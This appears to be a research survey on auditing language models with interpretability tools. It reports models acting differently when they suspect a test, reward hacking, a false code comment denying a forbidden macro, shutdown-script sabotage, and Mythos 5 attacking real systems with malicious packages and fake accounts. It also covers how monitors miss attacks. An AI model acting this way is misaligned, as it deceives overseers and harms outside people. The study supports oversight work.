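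Auditing commercial models is also difficult because the model may recognise the audit. This evaluation awareness can make it behave better than it would in real use. When Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, but the model often wrote that it thought it was in a test. To learn how the model would behave if it were less suspicious, the researchers used steering vectors, which are directions added to or subtracted from a model's activations to change its behaviour.

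The usual way to make one is simple:

1. Write two prompts that are as similar as possible, except that one tells the model it is being tested.
2. Run the model on both and record the activations at the same layer, h_test and h_control.
3. Subtract one from the other to get the vector, v = h_test − h_control.
4. In a new scenario, replace each activation h with h − αv, where α sets the strength.

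For example, if a layer had only two activations, and they were (0.9, 0.2) for the test prompt and (0.3, 0.4) for the other, the vector would be (0.6, −0.2). If the activations in a new scenario were (0.7, 0.5), subtracting half the vector would change them to (0.4, 0.6).

With steering against evaluation awareness, Sonnet 4.5's measured misalignment rose from 0% to roughly 8%. The natural explanation is that the model had been behaving well partly because it suspected a test. There are other possibilities:

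- **General damage.** A large enough change to a model's activations can impair it, and an impaired model may behave badly for reasons unrelated to tests. Researchers can check for this by steering with random vectors of the same size.
- **Loss of caution.** A prompt about testing may also bring to mind scrutiny, rules or AI safety. Subtracting the vector could then make the model less careful as well as less suspicious. Random vectors would not reveal this.
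- **Selection.** If researchers try several vectors and report the one with the largest effect, the figure will tend to be too high.

Later work on Claude Opus 4.6 supports the natural explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Anthropic made vectors for that model by comparing a prompt about testing with a matched prompt at every layer. Steering results were available for nine alignment tests, but the model showed almost no evaluation awareness on six of them even before steering. On the other three, stronger steering reduced both the suspicion the model wrote down and a separate measure of unspoken suspicion. Such vectors therefore seem to reduce suspicion, but they could also reduce caution.

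The 8% makes the original 0% less reassuring. But it is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use, because researchers design these scenarios to tempt a model and nobody deploys the steered version.

### Turning activations into words

To make a steering vector, researchers have to know what they are looking for. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the paired copies of a model that put activations into words and then rebuild them, don't require this. The verbaliser turns an activation vector h (the list of activations at one point in the text) into an explanation z, and the reconstructor sees only z. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the two together to minimise the average squared error:

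L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. They reported the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average of all the vectors. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Their NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

These formulas don't require the explanation to make sense, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers largely prevented this by first training both copies on summaries of ordinary text. They then checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the reconstructor was getting most of its information from the ordinary meaning of the words.

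During the audit of Opus 4.6, NLAs helped explain why an early version sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the explanations kept mentioning Russian before anything in the prompt clearly suggested it. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed a later mention of vodka to champagne. They suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. This is a strong result because the researchers could check their suspicion against the data.

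In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and a graph of its SAE features supported this. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. An auditor who read only the explanation at that point might have reported that the model was lying.

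### Unspoken suspicion

The main safety result from the NLAs was about evaluation awareness. In one test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to take destructive actions while writing code. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explanations showed awareness of being tested in 16% of cases, though the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and below 1% on conversations from real users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

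Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did two further checks on whether the verbaliser had simply learned what tests look like. First, they rewrote prompts to sound more natural, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a request from someone in a laboratory. The measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests, though some differences were small enough to be noise. Second, they steered the model towards or away from awareness on six tests, and the measurement moved in the expected direction each time.

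These checks show that the measurement responds to the right things, but not that the percentages are accurate. The researchers counted a transcript as showing test awareness if the explanation at any of 50 randomly chosen points mentioned a test, so checking a different number of points would have produced a different percentage. Two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding work also met this criterion, and both were conversations about designing tests. The method can therefore count a model as believing it is being tested when it is only discussing tests.

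The NLA also missed suspicion that the model had written down. On a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, NLA explanations revealed suspicion less often than reading the transcripts did. This was partly because the explanations covered only 50 points in a long answer. But even explanations taken right next to the model's written suspicions left them out, and the researchers did not know why. An NLA can miss a suspicion the model has just expressed, so finding no suspicion with one is weak evidence that the model has no unspoken suspicions.

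A small experiment offers better evidence that explanations can describe a belief that affects behaviour. The researchers told Opus 4.6 in the system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation and used the reconstructor to turn this edit into a steering vector. Adding the vector at a single point in the prompt made the model give odd numbers much more often, while a random vector had less effect. The edit changed only what the model seemed to expect, without asking for odd numbers.

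### Invented explanations

NLA explanations often contain fabricated details. For a rhyming couplet about a rabbit, one explanation included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, another included a specific source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby points in the text. They therefore looked for repeated themes when reading the explanations.

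However, they could measure these errors only for claims about the text, which anyone can check. The important claims in an audit are about the model's reasoning, and nobody knows how often those are invented. For example, Claude Mythos Preview once used a macro in a training task that forbade macros, and added a line to its code saying it had not. The NLA's explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader. The false line makes that plausible even without the NLA, but accusing a model of deception based on an explanation alone would be risky.

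The researchers also tried NLAs on the model from the auditing game, with an AI agent as the auditor. Without access to the training data, agents with NLAs found the hidden goal in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents that had only other interpretability tools or none. This is an improvement on the 2025 game, in which the team without training data failed, but the agents with NLAs still missed the goal in most attempts.

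Earlier work also helped the auditor. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network because that work had found a feature for reward model errors there. The explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned some of the odd behaviours but not the goal behind them. An auditor would not know which layer to choose in an unfamiliar model. Trying many layers would take a lot of compute, since each NLA requires training two copies of the model and then generates hundreds of tokens for each activation vector.

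### Probes for cheating

Probes take much less compute to run, so developers can use them to monitor models continuously. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies them to reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing what its developers wanted. Goodfire studied three of the most capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts.

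To find an internal signal of hacking, Goodfire used the same arithmetic as for a steering vector, but with averages over many examples:

d = mean(h when hacking) − mean(h when honest)

A monitor can then use the direction d as the weights of a linear probe. Goodfire derived its direction from simple artificial coding examples, then searched ordinary internet text for passages that activated it strongly. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about an AI system that hid information in an image to complete its task. Neither resembles the artificial examples, so the direction seems to represent a general idea of gaming a measure.

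Goodfire reports that its probes caught hacks that monitors of written reasoning missed, and that they worked well beyond the data used to make them. During training, developers could use such probes to stop an attempt in progress or repair a task that rewards cheating. OpenAI also uses activation probes in its internal monitoring.

Goodfire's claim that models "know" when they are hacking goes further than this evidence. The internet passages activated the same signal without any cheating, so the signal can be interpreted as representing the concept of cheating. To show that a model knows it is hacking, the probe would have to distinguish a model that cheats from one that discusses cheating, or that notices a loophole and decides not to use it. Goodfire also describes hacking broadly, with examples that include recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered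 solution. Some of the attempts it counted may therefore involve no intention to deceive.

A probe that works well for common misbehaviour may be far less useful for rare misbehaviour. Suppose a probe catches 95% of hacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest attempts. If half of 1,000 attempts are hacks, it flags 475 hacks and 5 honest attempts. If only one attempt in 100,000 is an attack on a real system, then among 10 million attempts it flags 95 attacks and about 100,000 harmless attempts. Someone would have to investigate every flagged attempt, probably with a slower method.

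### What internal evidence added in real incidents

The second situation is close to what Anthropic faced in 2026, when it searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It found four incidents, all in cybersecurity exercises, and in September it published an assessment that covers three of them in depth. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

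Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic took these statements largely at face value and reported that the model appeared to have attacked real systems by mistake. By September, Anthropic considered this claim too strong. Its researchers had shown the tool results from the incident to other copies of Mythos 5, one at a time and without context, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged the systems to be real for only about 1% of its actions.

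The researchers also restarted the model from different points in the transcript, with small changes:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Added signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to its plan | It said the target might be real in 88% of cases instead of about 11%, but acted outside the sandbox about as often (roughly 45%) |
| Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | It never continued with the original upload, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it |
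| Reminded it of the permitted targets immediately before its next action | It stopped 90% of the time |
| Gave the same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped 40% of the time |
| Told it that the answer to a question about harm would be private | It admitted possible harm 27% of the time instead of 13% |

These results suggest that the model interpreted evidence in ways that allowed it to continue, and that its own recent activity weakened the effect of instructions. They don't show that it secretly knew the truth. It largely stopped when the evidence was unambiguous, whereas a model that was pretending not to know might have continued.

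Interpretability added little to this. Anthropic used NLAs and a method called the template lens, which measures how closely an activation vector resembles the average vector preceding a particular word. Together they suggested that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state supported. Anthropic called this evidence weak. It put the most trust in the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions because researchers had more experience interpreting them, even though the written reasoning had misled Anthropic in July.

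Researchers could also compare what Mythos 5 wrote with what it did in a separate incident, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press for its approval.

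AISI's researchers got clear results without reading activations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary that the model relied on to remember its earlier work, adding statements that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. With about four statements added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

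This is fairly direct evidence that Mythos 5 could recognise an action as forbidden and still take it. But the question may have prompted the recognition. In runs where they attacked, models wrote about possible harm only 11–57% of the time, depending on the model. A model that never considered the harm has a different fault from one that considered it and carried on, and developers would need to correct them differently. An activation monitor could help distinguish these faults if researchers could show that it measured what the model was considering at that moment.

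Internal evidence could also help settle a disagreement about why newer models attacked much less often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought better alignment training might be the reason, while AISI could not rule out that the models had recognised a test. Järviniemi and colleagues noticed more suspicion of a test in Claude Opus 5.5's written reasoning, and left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their study because it was too aware of the simulation. To find out how much of the improvement would hold in real use, researchers would also need to measure suspicion that models don't write down.

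### When reading the reasoning is enough

Investigators often must rule out simpler explanations before they look for hidden goals. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown script so they could finish a series of maths problems. This looked like an early form of self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda at DeepMind examined the same scenario in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025).

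"Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?" (2025) examined why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down while it was solving maths problems. In the reasoning it wrote before acting, the model seemed to treat the problems as its main task and the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing them. The prompt had not specified which instruction took priority. When the researchers added that the model must allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished, the resistance disappeared in Gemini and in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They needed no probe or SAE, and a method that found a "shutdown avoidance" feature might have made self-preservation, the wrong explanation, more convincing.

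Their experiment is good evidence about that scenario, but it does not explain all resistance to shutdown. Palisade later reported that several models sometimes interfered with the script even when explicitly instructed not to. Similarly, Mythos 5 sometimes attacked in AISI's experiments after being told not to. Clearer prompts can rule out a misunderstanding, but investigators still have to explain any behaviour that continues.

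In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), Nanda had argued more broadly against relying on interpretability. He thought neither interpretability nor behavioural testing was likely to become reliable enough to show that a very advanced system was safe. Interpretability tools make errors and leave parts of a model unexplained, so a search that finds no deception may have missed it. He still wanted researchers to develop these tools as one safeguard among several, since a deceptive model would have to evade all of them.

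The value of combining safeguards depends on whether they fail in the same cases. If three monitors each miss 20% of attacks, only 0.8% of attacks get past all three when their failures are unrelated, but 20% do when they all miss the same attacks. A probe trained on cases labelled by a reasoning monitor could learn that monitor's mistakes, and adding it would then give less protection than adding a probe whose failures were unrelated.

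Tests on planted goals could make detection look easier or harder than it is, so it is hard to know how often the methods would fail on a real goal. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave badly whenever a particular trigger appeared, and found that ordinary safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. Other Anthropic researchers then made simple linear probes that predicted the bad behaviour almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99. They warned that the training used to plant the behaviour might have made the signal unusually easy to find. A goal that emerged gradually from many kinds of training might not have such a clear signal. On the other hand, the model in the auditing game was trained specifically to keep its goal secret, and a model with a real goal might not have had such training.

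The main objection to relying on written reasoning, made by Lindsey, is that it is becoming less informative. It can also be misleading. In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 wrote a great deal about what it was doing, but its faulty reasoning made the attack look harmless. In testing, Anthropic's new monitors that read reasoning after the event missed this incident because the model's arguments led them to conclude that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the same kinds of behaviour.

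## Which testing standards were lost, and which came back?

Before an auditor relies on a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a written description of a neuron, someone should show that the method would give a different result if there were nothing to find. By 2021, researchers knew several ways to check this. Those who studied probes kept using their own check, but people who moved to newer methods often stopped using the old checks and returned to them only after the newer methods gave disappointing results. Tests of whether an explanation helps its reader, which Doshi-Velez and Kim valued most in 2017, were rare then and still are.

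### Probes that memorise

A probe that labels parts of speech correctly may have learned the grammar itself from its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 parts of speech. If "cat" drew "verb", it counted as a verb in every sentence. The network could not have learned these labels, so a probe could get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They called this a control task, and calculated

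selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe trained on activations from ELMo, a language network from 2018, scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the larger one's accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar because it did almost as well on labels unrelated to grammar. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task.

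Selectivity could also reverse a conclusion. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have given higher accuracy only because it made individual words easier to identify.

Other researchers disputed the details. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already had the activations, which takes account of how hard it is to predict the labels from the activations. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probing method scored 74% on random labels, although other results in the paper suggested that the method learned little by itself. The paper therefore questioned the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone.

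But probing papers still use the idea. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than the baseline, while most probes trained on the real labels were almost perfect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the check to a model's written reasoning, where a probe might score well just by detecting an activation's position in the reasoning. The paper therefore shuffles labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in its main results beat their controls.

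### Features in untrained networks

Researchers can't run a control task directly on an SAE, because control tasks randomise labels and an SAE trains without them. They can instead randomise the network, as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps in 2018. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with its one-layer language model, and feature descriptions scored clearly better for the trained network than for a random one.

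In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested larger models. They took the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and made a random version of each by replacing its weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on both versions and had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE. To score a description, a language model read text with certain words marked and judged whether the marks matched the description.

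Features from random networks scored relatively low in the smallest models, which fits Anthropic's result, but in the largest models their scores overlapped with those from trained networks. When the researchers fed a trained network noise instead of words, the scores fell nearly to chance, so the test could at least detect a complete lack of structure.

A description of a feature in a random network can be accurate without referring to anything the network has learned. A random network passes on some of the structure of its input, and most of its features responded to one token or a few, so a description such as "the word 'bank'" can be correct. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, but the scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues concluded that a high average score is not enough to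 show that an SAE has found something the network learned. They did not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained networks.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others. Four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance in these activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The SAEs found mainly the most common features. Auditors could therefore miss a feature connected with a hidden goal, since it might be active very rarely.

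One study compared ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with versions in which part of the SAE stayed at or near its random starting values, using activations from real language models. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for the quality of their descriptions, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted changes to a model's answers.

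However, one of the three restricted versions could still learn a good deal. It let each direction move until its cosine similarity to its starting point fell to 0.8 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). A direction that starts perpendicular to a real feature can then reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that the usual scores aren't enough to validate an SAE, but weaker evidence that ordinary SAEs are no better than random ones.

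### One neuron, three meanings

The usual way to interpret a neuron is to collect the text that activates it most and look for a pattern. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with a neuron in the last layer of BERT, Google's language network. Of 164,246 Quora questions, the ones that activated the neuron most were about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, they described characters taking documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie out of a pocket or case. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have confidently drawn the wrong conclusion about the neuron.

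To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets made up of the sentences that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of random sets. The patterns were therefore real, but they varied between collections of sentences. Across four collections, a neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

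The researchers also tried random directions, which combine neurons in arbitrary proportions, and both annotators found patterns in 82% of the resulting sets of sentences. A clear pattern was therefore no evidence that a neuron was a meaningful unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues explained that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and that each collection of text covers only a small part of the range of possible activations, so the sentences furthest in any direction are likely to resemble one another.

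*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) showed that a neuron can seem to represent one simple concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. It advised researchers to test every interpretation on several collections. This takes little extra work, but it did not become routine. When OpenAI released explanations of every neuron in GPT-2 XL in 2023, it acknowledged that even high-scoring explanations might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) addressed the problem by taking examples for each neuron from at least two parts of a varied collection and by concentrating on neurons that promote one particular next word, but it accepted that the illusion could still occur.

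### Simulation without people

OpenAI's explanations came with an automated form of forward simulation. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, replaced the person who reads an explanation with GPT-4. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise the procedure:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and pick the 20 that activate a neuron most.
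2. Show GPT-4 these texts and the neuron's activation on each token, and ask what the neuron responds to.
3. Give the explanation to a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some text.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

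The simulator made it possible to score explanations of 307,200 neurons, far more than any group of students could have scored. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people. Scores were also lower in later layers and larger models.

The procedure also differed from the 2017 version in what was predicted. In forward simulation tests, people predict a model's output, whereas GPT-4 predicted the activation of one neuron inside the model. An explanation can make these predictions perfectly accurate and still leave the neuron's purpose unknown. For example, a neuron that responds to full stops might indicate that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences.

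Bills and colleagues had a stricter score that dealt with this. They put the simulated activations into GPT-2 XL and measured how far its predictions moved:

score = 1 − (change in output with simulated activations) / (change in output with the neuron fixed at its average)

A perfect simulation scores 1, and one no better than always guessing the neuron's average scores 0. Calculating this score took a lot of computing power, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

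*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. Neurons responded to only 64% of the text generated to fit their explanations, and the explanations covered only 50% of the text that activated the neurons. One neuron whose explanation was "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

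They also showed how a poor explanation could get a high score. Suppose the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron responds only to 2000. The score used ten excerpts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. The mistake affects the score only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one in 1,000 excerpts contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so this explanation will almost always get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

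Next, Huang and colleagues tested whether the neurons did what their explanations implied. For a neuron that supposedly represented years, they could copy its activation from a prompt such as "The year after 2000 is" into the same prompt with a different year, and see whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons had the expected effects. This result is weaker evidence against the explanations than the errors in the text, because changing one neuron may do little if many neurons represent years together.

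Researchers then made scoring cheaper, which helped them interpret more features but made the test less like the original. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced scores based on how well a language model classifies examples, rather than how well it predicts every activation. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that it could explain 1.5 million features for as little as $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Heap and colleagues used these scores and found similar results for trained and random networks. By 2026, some researchers had returned to the stricter kind of test. Tigges and colleagues put simulated activations back into a model and measured how much damage they repaired, much as Bills and colleagues had done on a smaller scale.

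### Proxy tasks and the 2017 scheme

DeepMind's proxy tasks revived Doshi-Velez and Kim's demand that researchers show what a method is good for. On one such task, detecting harmful prompts, SAEs did worse than linear probes.

This resembles an application-grounded evaluation because detecting harmful prompts is a real task. But the SAE's features go to a classifier rather than a person, and the test measures the classifier's accuracy, so it can't show whether a person would understand the features or make better decisions with them. In this respect it is closer to functionally-grounded evaluation, which uses a formal measure in place of people.

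Proxy tasks are also harder to validate now than they were in 2017. Researchers can test whether a short list of rules helps doctors by recruiting some doctors, but they cannot yet test a method on a future model. The closest substitute is to choose a method using one generation of models and then test it unchanged on the next.

The newer standard is stricter in one way. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to compare a system's explanations with explanations written by people, while DeepMind's team compares methods with the simplest alternative, even one that explains nothing. Without a probe for comparison, an SAE that detected harmful prompts fairly well would have looked like a success in 2024.

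### Reinvention, or new problems?

| Standard | Early form | What happened next | Later form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with something random | Scrambled networks (2018) and control tasks (2019) | Probing kept it; work on SAEs used it irregularly | SAEs on random networks (2025) and partly random SAEs (2026) |
| Several collections of text | BERT illusion (2021) | OpenAI admitted the risk in 2023 but scored explanations on one corpus | Examples from varied sources (2024) |
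| Forward simulation | People predict a model's output (2017–2020) | AI simulators replaced people in 2023, and cheaper scores followed | Simulated activations put back into the model (2026) |
| Usefulness for a task | Real users doing real work (2017) | Reconstruction error became the usual measure of SAEs | Proxy tasks (2025) |
| Help for a reader | Controlled experiments with people (2018–2020) | Few papers included them | AI agents as auditors (2026) |

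Saphra and Wiegreffe accuse mechanistic interpretability of repeating old methods and old arguments, including those over whether correlation is enough to explain a network, whether to study simple features or complicated groups of components, and how flexible a probe should be. A defender could reply that the objects of study had changed. An SAE has no labels, GPT-2 XL has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and nobody in 2017 was trying to audit a model that might detect the audit.

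The reply is most convincing for simulation. Experiments with students could not have tested 307,200 explanations, so replacing people with a model was a real adaptation, although it changed what the test measured. The reply also holds for proxy tasks, because the people who set the old standards could study the model that hospitals or lenders would use.

That explanation works much less well for the other standards. Researchers needed no new ideas to train an SAE on a random network, since the test of saliency maps had already shown how, and checking a neuron on a second collection of text was even simpler. Ignorance cannot be the whole explanation either, because Anthropic ran a random comparison in 2023 and OpenAI acknowledged the danger of unfamiliar text in the same year. But the field did not require these checks before taking a result seriously. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still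 list missing baselines among the field's main problems, along with papers that report carefully selected examples and leave out failures.

The accusation is therefore fair about controls and datasets but less so about simulation and tasks. It also applies to explainable AI, where researchers neglected the field's own most important standard.

### Whether the reader benefits

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation, and only 128 of those (0.7% of the total) included a study with people.

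The search relied on keywords, so it may have missed some studies, and some of the papers may never have claimed to help anyone understand a model. But even if it found only a tenth of the relevant studies, the true share would be about 7%. DARPA's programme, with its 12,700 participants, was therefore an exception. Researchers recommended testing explanations on their readers more often than they did it, so calling this standard "lost" slightly overstates how widely it had been followed.

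There seems to be no similar count for mechanistic interpretability. Its researchers do use human judges, but usually to ask whether an explanation looks right. Bills and colleagues had contractors evaluate explanations, and the contractors tended to prefer the ones with higher scores. Atkinson and Feucht describe a similar test of MAIA, an AI agent that runs experiments on neurons in image networks. In that test, researchers made artificial neurons whose correct explanations they knew, and human judges slightly preferred MAIA's explanations to those written by people.

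In 2020, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that the explanations people rated highly helped them predict a model's output. The blind auditing game of 2025 came closer to measuring real help than forced-choice tests do, because its teams had to find a hidden goal. But only four teams took part, with different kinds of access and often more than one way to find the answer, so the game couldn't show how much any one tool contributed.

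### AI agents as readers

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't test the same model twice once they know what is wrong with it. An AI agent can start again with no memory of the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used such agents to compare auditing tools on a much larger scale.

Researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or opposing AI regulation. Some versions learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained the models to deny the behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two types of training data and the two methods produced 56 models.

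The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It made 16 attempts at each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool made the model continue pieces of raw text, outside its usual role as an assistant, and raised success to 58.0%. The tool helped only when a second AI wrote a varied set of texts for the model to continue, and when the agent had to write them itself, it never used the tool in two thirds of attempts.

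Tools that read or changed activations did worse than the best tools that only used text. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four points on models with the stronger training in denial. SAEs gave little benefit overall, though they helped in particular cases. On one model, the agent found the hidden opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts, but in 8 of 16 when SAE features pointed it towards regulation. Two tools that needed no access to activations reached 15 of 16 on the same model.

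Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent does with it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE listed features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a useful clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Kaur and colleagues saw something similar in 2020, when a data scientist noticed a suspicious jump in a chart and decided it made sense. In both cases, testing the tool by itself would have made it look more useful than it was in practice.

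A tool could also distract the agent. Agents that read summaries of earlier automated tests questioned the model roughly one-third as often as agents without them, and followed up irrelevant suggestions from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries lowered the success rate to 30.9%.

Agents are imperfect substitutes for people, and a stronger agent might use the same tools better. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. But companies increasingly use AI agents to audit models, and in those audits the agent reads the explanations. Testing explanations on agents then comes close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim meant by application-grounded evaluation, although they had not considered AI agents as readers.

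### What false alarms cost

All 56 models in AuditBench had a planted fault, and agents were not penalised for nine wrong guesses if a tenth was right. The results therefore don't show how often a tool would lead an auditor to report a fault in a model that has none. One tool steered models towards honesty, but they often confessed to misalignment they did not have. The agents then followed false leads, and their success rate fell to 22.3%. A false confession could be even more misleading in a model without a fault, because the auditor would have nothing real to find.

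Suppose an auditor working without a tool catches 60% of faulty models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. With the tool, she catches 80% but flags 20% of sound ones. The table shows her results on 1,000 models, first when half are faulty and then when only 2% are.

| Models and method | Faulty models caught | Sound models flagged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 faulty, no tool | 300 | 25 | 775 |
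| 500 faulty, with tool | 400 | 100 | 800 |
| 20 faulty, no tool | 12 | 49 | 943 |
| 20 faulty, with tool | 16 | 196 | 800 |

When half the models are faulty, the tool helps her catch 100 more of them at the expense of 75 extra false alarms, and her verdicts are right more often. When only 20 are faulty, she catches four more but raises 147 extra false alarms, or about 37 per extra catch. Fewer than one in 13 of the models she flags is then faulty, compared with about one in five without the tool. A benchmark containing only faulty models would show the improvement from 60% to 80% but not the extra false alarms.

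The tool would still be worth using, despite the extra alarms, if releasing a dangerous model were more than 37 times as bad as delaying a safe one. But a company can make that judgement only if someone has measured the false alarms. The husky experiment of 2016 couldn't measure them either, because every student saw a bad classifier.

### The 2026 proposals

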